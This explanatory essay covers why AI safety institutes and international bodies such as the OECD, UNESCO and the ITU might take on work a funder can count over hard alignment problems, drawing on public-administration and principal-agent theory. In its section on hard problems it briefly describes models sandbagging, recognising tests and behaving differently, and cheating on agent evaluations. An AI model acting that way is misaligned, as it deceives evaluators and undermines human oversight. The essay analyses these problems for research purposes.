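# Mandate expansion incentives in AI safety institutes and international bodies

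## The bodies, their mandates and the problems they might neglect

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States opened the first two in November 2023. Less than a year later, Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, counted seven jurisdictions with some version of one. International organisations founded decades ago for other work have also taken up AI. They include the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies that works on economic policy; UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture; and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. Public bodies sometimes add, drop or redirect tasks for reasons that have little to do with which problem matters most. It is unclear whether such reasons pull AI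 bodies towards work that a funder can see and count, and away from the hardest questions about whether AI systems are safe.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the parent ministry of Britain's AI Security Institute, reported in its annual accounts for 2025 to 2026 that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. A minister can repeat that number in Parliament, but nobody can yet put a number on whether today's safety techniques will hold for stronger systems. The AI Security Institute (2026) discussed this problem, among other things, in a four-page letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026. It wrote of today's techniques that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global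 action* (2026).

The institute has tested thirty models and still has no answer, but these two facts don't establish neglect. Its staff may have learned how thin the evidence is by testing those models. The count is a measurement and the letter is an expert judgement, and the idea that incentives connect them is so far only a guess.

### Five bodies

The junior minister Clark (2025) told Parliament in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* that ministers created the UK AI Security Institute to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". In another ministerial answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) described its job as building an evidence base for government decisions. The institute is not a regulator, and companies give it access to models before release voluntarily. By its own account, it has £66 million a year, more than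 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. The institute's place in government may be shifting. Its website describes it as a directorate of DSIT, but in September 2026 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee sent its letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) to an AI minister at the Cabinet Office and a newly named department for business, innovation, science and trade.

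The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It has had three names in three years: the US AI Safety Institute, then from June 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has much less funding than the British institute, though published comparisons differ. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gives its budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million because it includes this year's half of a $10 million government loan, which accounts for the difference. By that count, the British institute has almost six times the funding,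 and it has more than three times the staff. Transformer adds that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to the centre.

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) lists the OECD and UNESCO recommendations on AI among the frameworks and principles that national strategies, codes and laws later joined. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, groups the OECD with the G7 and G20 as forums that help governments reach political consensus and set norms. The ITU mainly sets technical standards and allocates radio frequencies.

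| Body | Founded | Formal mandate | Legal powers | Main source of money | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | Ministerial decision: scientific understanding of advanced AI risks | None over developers | UK government, £66m a year before the 2026 increase | Over 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations |
| US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | 2023, re-established 2025 | Commerce Secretary's decision: voluntary standards, security testing, assessment of foreign systems | None; voluntary agreements with developers | Congress, $10m a year, plus a loan | Under a third of the UK institute's staff |
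| OECD | 1961 | Treaty: economic growth, living standards, world trade | Can adopt binding decisions; its AI principles are a non-binding recommendation | Member states' dues and voluntary contributions | About 40 member states; 3,000 to 4,000 staff |
| UNESCO | 1945 | Treaty: peace through education, science and culture | Conventions bind states that ratify them; its AI ethics recommendation does not bind | Member states' dues and voluntary contributions | Over 190 member states; roughly 2,000 staff |
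| ITU | 1865 | Treaty: telecommunications, radio spectrum, technical standards | Radio Regulations bind members; most technical standards are voluntary | Member states' contributions, company membership fees and charges | Over 190 member states; under 1,000 staff |

Staff numbers for the three international organisations are rough and cover everyone on the payroll, most of whom never touch AI.

### Mandates, and three ways they change

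A body's *mandate* is the tasks that a law, treaty, ministerial decision or resolution of its members formally gives it. Its *principal* is the minister, legislature or group of member states that authorises and funds it and can redirect it. Political scientists took the word from the economics of contracts, where a principal hires an agent who usually knows more about the job. International organisations also have a *secretariat*, a permanent staff whose interests can differ from those of the member states.

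Some mandates are easier to change than others. Member states seldom amend the treaties behind the OECD, UNESCO and the ITU, but a British or American minister can quickly rewrite an institute's task list. In June 2026, a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill that would put the US centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

*Mandate expansion* is growth in what a body does, whether its formal mandate changes or only its daily work. The ITU, for example, can hold a conference on AI without a treaty amendment. Critics who think such growth is unauthorised or harms the core task call it *mission creep*, so that term implies disapproval. A body has *issue ownership* when others treat it as the natural place to take an issue, whether or not it has a legal claim. A body can be given a task without having issue ownership. Transformer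 calls the US centre the government's primary office for overseeing the development of the most advanced models, yet found it only peripherally involved when the administration put export controls on two Anthropic models in 2026.

Adding tasks, replacing tasks and renaming a body are different changes, though people often confuse them. The US centre's latest change is almost purely a renaming. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now lists the same six almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI" and vaguer references to a NIST laboratory. The likely cause is a presidential order to rename AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects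 on the space agency.

Added tasks are easy to spot because somebody usually announces them. The White House's AI Action Plan of 2025 gave the US centre a list of new assignments. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to carry out those that concern the country's readiness for AI, against an operating budget of $15 million. If tasks arrive without money, staff must drop or cut back other work, so an addition on paper becomes the third sort of change, replacement, in practice. Bodies rarely announce what they have stopped doing. The conversion of June 2025 is harder to classify than the later renaming, because it combined a new name and a new political brief with model testing that, on Transformer's account, continued as before. Names are weaker evidence of a change in mandate than task lists, and the division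 of staff and money is the best evidence of the three, where it is published.

### Alignment, evaluation and three problems without an accepted method

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. The problem arises because engineers train a modern model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs look right on a great many examples, and then have to find out what else the training produced. An international expert panel concluded in early 2025 that developers "still understand little about how their general-purpose AI models operate" (quoted in Kerry and colleagues).

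Evaluators give a model tasks or situations, record what it does and score the result. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether the model can break into a computer network, while others measure tendency, such as whether it tries to break in when that would get a job done faster. Much of this is now routine. The questions below are *hard problems* in the sense that no method for settling them is generally accepted.

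**Does a test draw out a model's full ability?** A score depends on the set-up: the wording of the instructions, the tools, the time allowed, the number of attempts. Let *T* be the set-ups that the evaluators tried and *S* all the set-ups that anyone might ever try. Then

$$\max_{s \in T} \text{score}(s) \;\le\; \max_{s \in S} \text{score}(s).$$

The public is exposed to the right-hand side, but evaluators measure only the left. Nobody can search all of *S*, so the size of the gap is unknown, and after release a very large number of users start searching. A failed attempt at a dangerous task therefore shows only that these evaluators did not get the model to do it in the time they had. A model might also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Successes can mislead too, since a model that finds the answer key may not have shown the skill being tested. The US centre's research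 blog has a post entitled *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*.

**Does a model behave differently when it recognises a test?** The Associated Press report on the US centre compares AI testing with government car crash tests. Unlike cars, AI models sometimes notice that they are being tested, and remark in their written reasoning that a scenario looks staged. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but they cannot certify that they have removed every clue, and a model may pick up on clues that a person would miss. Asking the model whether it recognised the test is not much help if its honesty is in doubt. Training it to stop remarking on tests could remove the remarks but not the recognition, which would leave evaluators worse off than before.

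A model's test score may not predict its behaviour in use, because even a perfect test that the model doesn't recognise as a test covers only a sample of situations. If a model passes all of 3,000 trials, a standard statistical rule puts the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate at about 3/*n*, or one in a thousand. For a system that handles a million requests a day, that still allows up to about a thousand failures daily. The rule also holds only if the trials resemble real use, which is uncertain. To check, researchers would need to compare test scores with models' later behaviour in use, but companies hold most of those records, the worst outcomes are rare, and developers replace models within months.

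The US centre has worked on parts of this. Its NIST publications include a report on the statistical validity of language-model evaluations and another on the challenges of monitoring AI systems after deployment. On 24 November 2026 it released draft guidance, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, for instance in making a weapon. Comments are open until February 2027, which suggests the methods are still unsettled.

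That draft also shows that visible work and work on hard problems can overlap. *Visible work* produces output that a funder can see and count within a budget cycle, such as summits, reports, toolkits and numbers of tests. The draft is visible because it is a guidance document, but it also deals with a difficult measurement. The worry is that these bodies might neglect work that may produce nothing countable for years, or may show that a popular test's results don't mean what everyone hoped.

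### Why a body might leave these problems alone

Neglect of a problem has to be judged by the staff, money, computing time and senior attention it receives, because a well-funded team can work for years on a problem, such as models recognizing when they are being tested, and still fail. Where a problem is neglected, incentives are one of several possible explanations.

The most mundane explanation for a body's neglect of a problem is that the problem was never its job. The treaties of the OECD, UNESCO and the ITU don't call for a laboratory that studies sandbagging, so a telecommunications agency that leaves the subject alone is doing what its members designed it to do. That explanation would not excuse the British institute for neglecting alignment, which it lists among its research areas along with control (how people can oversee a system that is somewhat misaligned). The US centre falls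 in between. Its six tasks include developing evaluation methods and testing for "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples, but alignment appears in none of them.

A body may also have a mandate to work on a problem but lack the means. The IFP estimate suggests that the US centre has far less money than it needs. Skill seems less of an obstacle there. NIST describes the centre's teams as small, but its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment work on OpenAI's models. Access may be the tightest limit, because both institutes depend on the consent of the companies they test. More money will not by itself give them the usage records they need to check whether test scores predict how models behave in use. If means are the real constraint, work on hard problems should grow when means increase. One way to test this is to see how the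 British institute divides the extra £120 million that the Treasury announced for testing, research and technical standards.

Incentives are the better explanation when a body has been given a task and has the staff and access to do it, but still moves effort towards whatever its principal can count. Evidence for that would be a shift in budgets or staff after the principal changes what it rewards, or cuts to slow research but not to summits or the number of tests. A principal can also want less publicity. In June 2026, according to Transformer, the Trump administration stopped the US centre from publishing its assessments of models, which are among an institute's most visible work.

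These explanations also overlap, which will make the evidence harder to interpret. The principal who prefers countable results is usually the one who sets the budget and decides what goes into the mandate. If alignment research is short of money or missing from a list of six tasks, the principal's own incentives may be the cause.

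## Why organisations seek new work, and why they sometimes refuse it

Economists and political scientists have argued for more than half a century about what the people who run public bodies want. The best-known answer is a bigger budget. Niskanen built a small mathematical model of this in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) and expanded it in a 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. The model doesn't by itself explain why agencies spread into new fields, though people often use it to do so.

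### Niskanen's model

The American economist William Niskanen thought that a government bureau offers its sponsor, usually a legislature or a ministry, a year's output for a year's budget, whereas a shop sells its goods one at a time. The sponsor can only accept or reject the whole package. Niskanen also assumed that the head of the bureau wants the largest budget available, provided it covers the cost of the promised output. He argued that salary, power and reputation all rise with the budget, and that even officials who want to do good will want more money to do it with.

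Let *Q* be the bureau's output, say the number of AI models that an institute tests in a year. The most that the sponsor would pay for *Q* tests, and what they cost, are

$$B = aQ - bQ^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad C = cQ.$$

Here *a* is roughly what the sponsor would pay for the first test, *b* sets how fast the value of further tests falls, and *c* is the cost of each one. Take *a* = 10, *b* = 1 and *c* = 6. Output is efficient when one more test is worth exactly what it costs:

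$$a - 2bQ = c, \qquad Q = \frac{a-c}{2b} = 2.$$

The sponsor would have paid 16 for those two tests and they cost 12, so the public is better off by 4. But the head of the bureau can go on adding tests until the budget only just covers the cost:

$$aQ - bQ^2 = cQ, \qquad Q = \frac{a-c}{b} = 4.$$

The budget and the cost are now both 24. The fourth test added 3 to what the sponsor would pay and 6 to the cost, but the sponsor never sees a price for that test alone. An auditor would find no waste, because every pound went on testing. If each test cost 4 instead of 6, the bureau would run five tests, the number at which the sponsor's willingness to pay peaks at 25. Those tests would cost only 20, and nobody inside the bureau would have a reason to disclose the 5 left over.

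All this depends on a sponsor that doesn't know, or doesn't ask, what a test costs. A minister who knew the price could order two tests for 12. In 1983 the political scientists Miller and Moe modelled the legislature as an active bargainer, and overproduction no longer followed automatically. Niskanen's own account was also less rigid than its reputation suggests. The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) notes that his book begins with a passive sponsor and later lets the sponsor's officers pursue their own interests. According to adambrown.info's reading notes, *Niskanen bureaucrats and politicians*, he had decided by 1975 that officials maximise the discretionary budget, the money left after paying for the output. In the example that is 4*Q* − *Q*², which is largest at *Q* = 2. The bureau would then run the right number of tests and keep the spare 4 for extra staff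 or pet projects. The 1968 version may fit AI testing better than it fits most public services, since few ministers can judge what a good evaluation should cost.

Niskanen's model covers a bureau with one product and predicts that the bureau will produce too much of it. It doesn't explain mandate expansion, such as why a telecommunications agency would take up AI or why a testing institute would start holding summits. Niskanen left bureaus with several products to later work, but the model can be stretched to cover them. In the example, a fifth test would add only 1 to the budget, while the first unit of a new subject that the sponsor valued as much as testing would add 9. A director who wanted a larger budget would therefore look for new subjects once the old one was saturated. But this assumes that the sponsor wants work on the new subject and wants this bureau to do it, which is most of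 what needs explaining.

Niskanen hints at how demand arises. He expected bureau heads to spend a good deal of time promoting a public "need" that somebody must meet whatever the cost. He also wanted governments to encourage bureaus to move into each other's fields, because a sponsor with several suppliers can compare them. By that reasoning, member states might benefit from the overlap between the OECD, UNESCO and the ITU on AI if they compared the three.

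### Do officials maximise their budgets?

Researchers can test part of the model without asking anyone about motives. In the example, if the cost of a test rises from 6 to 7, output falls from four to three and total spending falls from 24 to 21. Economists call demand elastic when, as here, quantity changes by a larger percentage than price. *Budget-Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (McGuire, 1981) was the first direct test of the theory. It compared the prediction of elastic demand, and a related one about how many workers public bodies hire, with existing research on government activity, which supported neither.

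Survey evidence also counts against Niskanen. In 1996 and 1997 the political scientist Julie Dolan asked American senior executives, the top managers of the federal civil service, and members of the public about spending on 15 government programmes. The executives wanted more spending than the public did on only two, the environment and foreign aid (Government Executive, 2002). Career officials at the health department wanted less than the public on health care, child care and AIDS research, all within their own department's remit. This evidence isn't decisive. Members of the public don't have to find the money, so an official can want less than they do and still want too much. A manager with frugal views on national spending may also fight hard for their own office's budget.

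The heads of American state agencies differ in how much growth they want. Bowling, Cho and Wright (2004), in *Establishing a continuum from minimizing to maximizing bureaucrats*, used surveys from 1964 to 1998 to place them on a scale from those who wanted no increase to those who wanted 15 percent or more. Arapis and Bowling (2020), in *From Maximizing to Minimizing*, used responses from 1974 to 2008 to examine which factors are associated with wanting no growth. They caution that the increase an administrator wants can differ from the one they request, and Niskanen's budget-maximising theory is about requests. *Altruism, accountability, and transparency*, a 2006 article on state budgeting, judged that most tests had shown the theory to be of limited validity. Budget maximising seems to describe only some officials well, so it can't serve as a general assumption about AI bodies, whose staff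 none of these surveys covered.

Niskanen's theory should fit international organisations better, because dozens of governments share supervision of each one and no single government gains much from doing it well. In *Staff Growth in International Organizations*, Vaubel, Dreher and Soylu (2003) gathered staff numbers for 27 of these organisations between 1950 and 2001. In the 24 whose membership grew, staff rose by an average of 3.2 percent a year and membership by 2.5 percent. OECD staff grew more than twice as fast as its membership. A separate statistical analysis found that the ITU's staff also grew more than in proportion to its membership.

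Those figures could reflect more work rather than bureaucratic bloat. An organisation with more members has more coordinating to do, and its members may have assigned it more tasks. The paper tries to account for changes in tasks by using counts of output where they are available. A bigger problem is that both series rise over fifty years, and two rising series will appear related whatever the cause. When the paper removes the trend, most of its results disappear, including the disproportionate growth of staff. The paper also measures only the number of employees, which would not change if an organisation moved half its people from telephone standards to AI.

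### Interesting work, autonomy and reputation

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy also assumed that officials are self-interested but reached a different conclusion. He argued that a bigger budget mostly helps lower-ranking officials, who gain jobs and chances of promotion but have little say over strategy. Senior officials, who do have a say, must win the money and then manage what it pays for. Dunleavy thought they would prefer a small, expert office close to ministers, with time for policy advice, and would pass routine services to contractors or separate agencies. He called this *bureau-shaping*. It could explain why senior British civil servants went along with the Next Steps reforms of the late 1980s and 1990s, which moved much of the government's operational work into semi-independent agencies. Researchers who later interviewed senior officials about those reforms were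 only partly persuaded. They thought Dunleavy had misread what officials wanted, drawn too sharp a line between managing and advising, and paid too little attention to the politics around them.

Bureau-shaping could help or harm work on hard problems, depending on who runs an AI safety institute. A scientist in charge may well find it more interesting to study whether models can tell when they are being tested than to run the same test on yet another model. The senior officials in Dunleavy's account, however, enjoy advising ministers, and a minister with a summit next month gets little help from a three-year study that may be inconclusive.

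The American political scientist James Q. Wilson collected cases of agencies trying to avoid new work, and the policy consultant davekasten retells several in a review of Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989). The FBI didn't want money for narcotics investigations, because its leaders saw that agents could never solve drug trafficking the way they could solve a kidnapping. The armed services accepted smaller budgets in return for less supervision by the Pentagon. The Department of Agriculture tried to give up the food stamp programme, which made up two-thirds of its budget, and this is hard to explain if agencies try to maximise their budgets.

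Wilson argues that executives value autonomy, meaning enough independence, and few enough rivals, for an agency to keep a clear sense of its own job, and that they welcome more money if it doesn't threaten that autonomy. He advised executives protecting their turf to look for tasks that nobody else performs, to fight off agencies that try to take over their own tasks, and to be wary of joint ventures and of tasks that are far from the agency's main work or likely to make enemies. Wilson had studied federal investigators in an earlier book, *The Investigators*. The Kirkus review of that book lists its managers' worries as rivalry, constraints, autonomy and protection from critics, as well as budget cuts. In 1968 Niskanen had assumed that even the ease of managing a bureau rises with its budget, and Wilson's cases suggest that this assumption is the budget theory's mistake.

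Agencies sometimes have to take on tasks they don't want. The Social Security Administration was good at sending pensions to old people, and its staff were proud of it. Then it also had to decide which applicants were disabled enough to qualify for benefits, which is slow and adversarial work. According to davekasten's account of the book, deadlines slipped, morale collapsed and the agency fought with Congress for years. If a minister gives an AI institute a task it doesn't want, the institute might do it badly, and its existing work might suffer too.

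Wilson chose his cases to make a point, so they show that agencies sometimes refuse new work, but not how often. He didn't expect anyone to do much better, and doubted that a general theory of organisations would ever exist. He did sort agencies by how much of their work outsiders can observe, which is relevant to why countable work crowds out other kinds.

Daniel Carpenter, another American political scientist, traced agencies' autonomy to their reputations. In his studies of the US Post Office, the Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), agencies gained autonomy when outsiders came to believe that they could do something no other body could. Outsiders look for different things, so one decision can raise an agency's standing with some of them and lower it with others. Patients and drug companies want the FDA to approve medicines quickly, while many doctors and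 legislators remember the drugs that turned out to be dangerous. Carpenter also distinguished between reputations for getting results, technical skill, moral purpose and following proper procedure.

As director of the FBI, J. Edgar Hoover cultivated a professional, nonpartisan image, but he also built close ties with presidents and congressmen that constantly threatened it, according to a historian quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Public choice theories of the FBI* (2016). A government AI institute has a similar problem pleasing more than one audience, because it needs the trust of ministers, outside researchers and the companies that give it access.

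Reputation can also make officials timid. The economist Clare Leaver's "minimal squawk" hypothesis is that officials who care about their careers may distort decisions to avoid public criticism. Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* contrasts this with Niskanen's theory. If an evaluator announced that a widely used safety test doesn't predict anything, it would annoy the companies that rely on the test and embarrass ministers who have quoted the results. Keeping quiet would have few consequences until something went wrong. An institute therefore has a reason to avoid some hard problems even when it has money for them, though this is an inference from Leaver's hypothesis and nobody has measured it in an AI institute.

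### International secretariats and powerful states

Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), doubted that the budget theory suited secretariats, noting that many officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had opposed their own organisations' then-recent expansion. They started instead from the German sociologist Max Weber's argument that modern people defer to bureaucracies because bureaucrats apply impersonal rules and know things that others don't. An international secretariat has both advantages, and it also gains a kind of moral authority from appearing neutral. UN officials, for instance, work hard to be seen as independent representatives of "the international community".

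Barnett and Finnemore describe three ways secretariats turn this authority into influence. They classify things, as when the UN refugee agency's definition helps settle who counts as a refugee. They also fix the meaning of broad words. Once "development" included rural life and basic human needs, the World Bank and other agencies had grounds to involve themselves in farming regions and family planning. Finally, they spread norms of good conduct, and this work tends to grow. The UN and the European Union began training police in non-Western countries. Professional police need courts to try the people they arrest, courts need lawyers, and lawyers need a code of law, so the training grew by sensible steps into a programme for rebuilding a legal system.

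The same sequence could happen in AI. A secretariat that publishes a definition of trustworthy AI can offer to measure who meets it, then to train officials in the countries that don't. This doesn't require anyone to scheme, and the staff may be right that each step is needed. But the sequence leads towards tasks that the staff already know how to do. Barnett and Finnemore cite the anthropologist James Ferguson's study of the World Bank in Lesotho. The bank's reports described a country that bore little resemblance to the one historians and geographers knew, but had exactly the problems the bank knew how to solve. A body staffed by economists or standards engineers might similarly come to see AI safety as a matter of indicators or technical standards, and leave out the parts that need a laboratory.

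Many scholars of international relations would reply that powerful states are in charge. In their view, secretariats promote a norm because strong governments like it, and secretariats that seem independent are only doing what those governments permit. Barnett and Finnemore accept that strong states sometimes drive what secretariats do, but they object to assuming this in advance, because a researcher who assumes that secretariats have no independence will never look for any.

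The staff figures give the principal-control view some support. Average growth fell from 4.6 percent a year before 1985 to 1.2 percent afterwards, and UNESCO shrank by 2.1 percent a year. Vaubel and colleagues attribute most of the slowdown to the United States, which cut its contributions to some organisations and left others, including UNESCO. If secretariats could expand as they liked, one member's displeasure should have mattered less. But control over an organisation's total size may still leave staff free to choose their subjects within it. Interviews accompanying a study of job postings suggest that staff may also expand in directions they expect the strongest members to like.

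Closer supervision doesn't reliably produce obedience either. Jankauskas, Knill and Bayerlein (2024), in *Principal control and the risk of agency slack in international organizations*, compared eight organisations, measuring how tightly member states controlled the staff separately from how inclined the staff were to pursue their own aims. They argue that control limits what staff can do but doesn't explain how hard staff will try to get around it. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (2022) compared 16 UN institutions and found two combinations of conditions that go with such independent behaviour. In both, staffing rules favour the secretariat, which also has either wide access to third parties or both extensive delegated authority and a vague mandate. UNESCO's mandate, peace through education, science and culture, is among the vaguest, so its staff may have more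 room than most, but a vague mandate wasn't enough on its own.

### Predictions for AI bodies

None of these writers had AI bodies in mind, so the predictions in the table below are inferences from their theories. The most useful test is an offer of money for an awkward task, which Niskanen's theory predicts a director will accept and Wilson's predicts a director will hesitate over. A change of government is another good test. If principals are in control, the work should change soon after they do, whereas Barnett and Finnemore's account implies that staff will continue familiar programmes under new labels. The reputation theory is the hardest to test because almost any decision pleases some audience, so a researcher has to say beforehand which audience matters. All the theories are hard to test on refusals, because officials usually decline work in private, before anyone announces it.

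| Theory | What an AI body would add | What it would refuse | What it would drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niskanen: budget maximising | More of its existing output than is worth the cost; new subjects if money comes with them | Tasks without money | Little by choice; unfunded work first |
| Dunleavy: bureau-shaping | Policy advice, small expert teams, research that senior staff find interesting | Large routine testing or inspection programmes | Routine work, by passing it to contractors or another agency |
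| Wilson: autonomy | Unclaimed tasks close to its existing skills | Tasks that bring rivals, enemies or closer supervision, such as licensing for a body that relies on companies' goodwill | Work that confuses its main job, even if well funded |
| Carpenter: reputation | Work that confirms what its most important audiences already admire | Tasks with a high risk of public failure | Work that has begun to cost it an important audience |
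| Barnett and Finnemore: expertise and authority | Definitions and principles, then the measurement, training and advice needed to apply them | Problems that don't fit its staff's methods | Very little; established routines continue |
| Principal control | Whatever its most powerful funders want | Whatever they oppose | Work that loses their support, soon after their priorities change |

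## Why measurable work displaces work that is hard to measure

Theories about why public bodies seek or refuse new tasks do little to explain how they divide their time among the tasks they already have. The standard economic account of that choice draws on an American argument over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents said teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a mathematical model in which the opponents can be right even if the scores are accurate and teachers respond strongly to bonuses. The same reasoning may apply to an AI safety institute whose minister can count the tests it runs on AI models but can't tell whether anyone is closer to knowing what those tests predict.

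### Two kinds of work and one staff

A simple version of the model needs only two kinds of effort. Let *t*₁ be an institute's effort on visible work and *t*₂ its effort on hard problems. The funder rewards each unit of effort at rates *a*₁ and *a*₂, and the effort costs the institute

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(t_1^2 + t_2^2\right) + c\,t_1 t_2.$$

The squared terms make each extra hour on a task harder than the one before. When *c* is positive, the last term makes each task harder as more time goes to the other, because both need the same people and computers. If *c* is 0, the tasks don't affect each other, and as it approaches 1, they become interchangeable uses of the same effort.

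The institute chooses the efforts that leave it with the largest reward after costs. At that point, one more unit of either kind of work earns exactly what it costs:

$$a_1 = t_1 + c\,t_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_2 = t_2 + c\,t_1.$$

Replacing *t*₁ in the second equation with *a*₁ − *c t*₂ and rearranging gives

$$t_2 = \frac{a_2 - c\,a_1}{1 - c^2}, \qquad\text{and likewise}\qquad t_1 = \frac{a_1 - c\,a_2}{1 - c^2}.$$

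The reward for visible work has a minus sign in the first formula, so a funder who raises that reward reduces work on hard problems, even without cutting the reward for working on them.

If *c* = 0.5, *a*₁ = 1 and *a*₂ = 0.6, the institute puts 0.93 units of effort into visible work and 0.13 into hard problems. These parameter values are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for an AI body. The reward rate for hard problems is 60 percent of the rate for visible work, but hard problems get only a seventh as much effort. If the funder cuts the reward for visible work to 0.6, the institute puts 0.4 into each. Work on hard problems triples, but visible work falls by more than half and total effort also falls.

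Work on hard problems stops once its reward is half the reward for visible work, or less. In the first example, the funder would only have to raise *a*₁ from 1 to 1.2 for the institute to spend all its effort on visible work, even though the reward for work on hard problems stayed the same.

Ministers don't pay institutes for each test they run. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied the model to American federal agencies and listed the blunter rewards and punishments that politicians use. Congress can hold an unpleasant hearing, change an agency's budget or widen its remit, and the president can dismiss political appointees or block an agency's plans. All of these take up time that politicians meant to save by delegating the work.

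Biber concludes that agencies do too little on a hard-to-measure goal when it conflicts with one that is easier to measure. This can happen even if an agency wants exactly what Congress wants. Congress can't be sure that it does, so it rewards the results it can see, and the agency responds to those rewards. An agency could avoid this by finding a better measure, but for some goals that is difficult. Several federal agencies have to protect rare animals that are good at hiding, so it is hard even to tell how the animals are doing. An AI safety institute has a similar problem measuring dangerous behaviour that is rare, especially if the model can recognise a test.

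The conflict between goals matters as much as the difficulty of measurement. If two kinds of work help each other, *c* is negative, and rewarding one produces more of both. With *c* = −0.5 and the original rewards of 1 and 0.6, effort on hard problems would be 1.47 instead of 0.13. This could happen at a testing institute, because staff who run many tests learn where the tests go wrong. They probably learn a lot from the first few models and much less from running the same tests on the thirtieth. So *c* might start negative and turn positive as testing becomes routine, which would make early experience a poor guide to later trade-offs.

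### Staff who care about hard problems

Holmstrom and Milgrom didn't assume that people do nothing without a bonus. Workers in their model enjoy the job up to a point, and teachers teach some higher-level thinking even when nobody rewards it. To allow for this, let *m* be the value that an institute's staff themselves place on each unit of work on hard problems. It adds to the funder's reward:

$$t_2 = \frac{a_2 + m - c\,a_1}{1 - c^2}.$$

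In the first example, staff divide their effort equally when *m* is 0.4, and put more into hard problems than visible work when *m* is higher. With *m* = 0.6, effort on hard problems rises to 0.93 and effort on visible work falls to 0.53. More generally, staff do some work on hard problems whenever *a*₂ + *m* is greater than *c a*₁, and they put more effort into hard problems than visible work whenever *a*₂ + *m* is greater than *a*₁.

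This is the main reply to a pessimistic reading of the model, and it is somewhat persuasive for AI institutes. People who take a government salary to study alignment could often earn more at an AI company, so they presumably care about the problem. *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans* (Ouchi, 1980) gives a more general reason for optimism. It argues that an organisation that runs on shared values is more efficient than one that runs on prices or rules when people largely agree on their goals but their performance is hard to judge. A research team in which everyone wants to know whether safety tests work comes close to meeting those conditions.

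But *m* raises the amount of work on hard problems without making that work less sensitive to the reward for visible work. With *c* = 0.5, each increase of 0.1 in that reward still reduces effort on hard problems by about 0.07 units, however devoted the staff are. Researchers' motives also matter less if someone else decides how they spend their time. If a director promises a minister ten test reports by March, a researcher who would rather study test validity will probably have to write test reports instead. And researchers who enjoy hard problems sometimes choose the most interesting one over the most useful one.

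Motivated staff also affect what a sensible funder should do. Suppose the funder can measure visible work perfectly and can't measure work on hard problems at all, so that *a*₂ is zero. Each extra unit of visible work displaces *c* units of work on hard problems. If the two kinds of work are worth *v*₁ and *v*₂ per unit to the public, the best reward for visible work is

$$a_1 = v_1 - c\,v_2,$$

provided *m* is large enough to keep staff working on hard problems at that rate. With *c* = 0.5 and hard problems worth twice as much as visible work, the best reward for visible work is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach the same conclusion about home repairs. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time, but not so easily whether the builder paid attention to detail and gave good advice. If the job is worthless without that care, and haste and care draw on the same attention, the homeowner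 should pay a fixed price with no bonus for speed. The equivalent for an AI institute would be a steady budget with few numerical targets, which many ministers would find hard to defend.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer with several tasks does better to put the easily measured ones in one job and the rest in another, so that strong rewards for the first job do not harm the second. However, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* warns that an agency that separates conflicting missions or ranks some goals above others may coordinate poorly or neglect a goal, which is the problem it was trying to solve.

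### Wilson's four types of agency

Wilson came to a similar view in *Bureaucracy* without algebra, by asking what a manager can observe. He distinguished an agency's outputs, which are what its staff do from day to day, from its outcomes, which are what changes in the world as a result. A police officer's outputs include patrols and arrests, while the desired outcome is a safer street. Wilson sorted agencies by whether managers can observe the outputs, the outcomes, both or neither.

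| Type | Outputs visible? | Outcomes visible? | Wilson's examples | Nearest AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Tax collection, postal service | Running an established test to obtain a score |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Armed forces in peacetime | Testing models for safety, writing AI standards, holding summits |
| Craft | No | Yes | Armed forces in wartime | Searching for a way past a model's safeguards |
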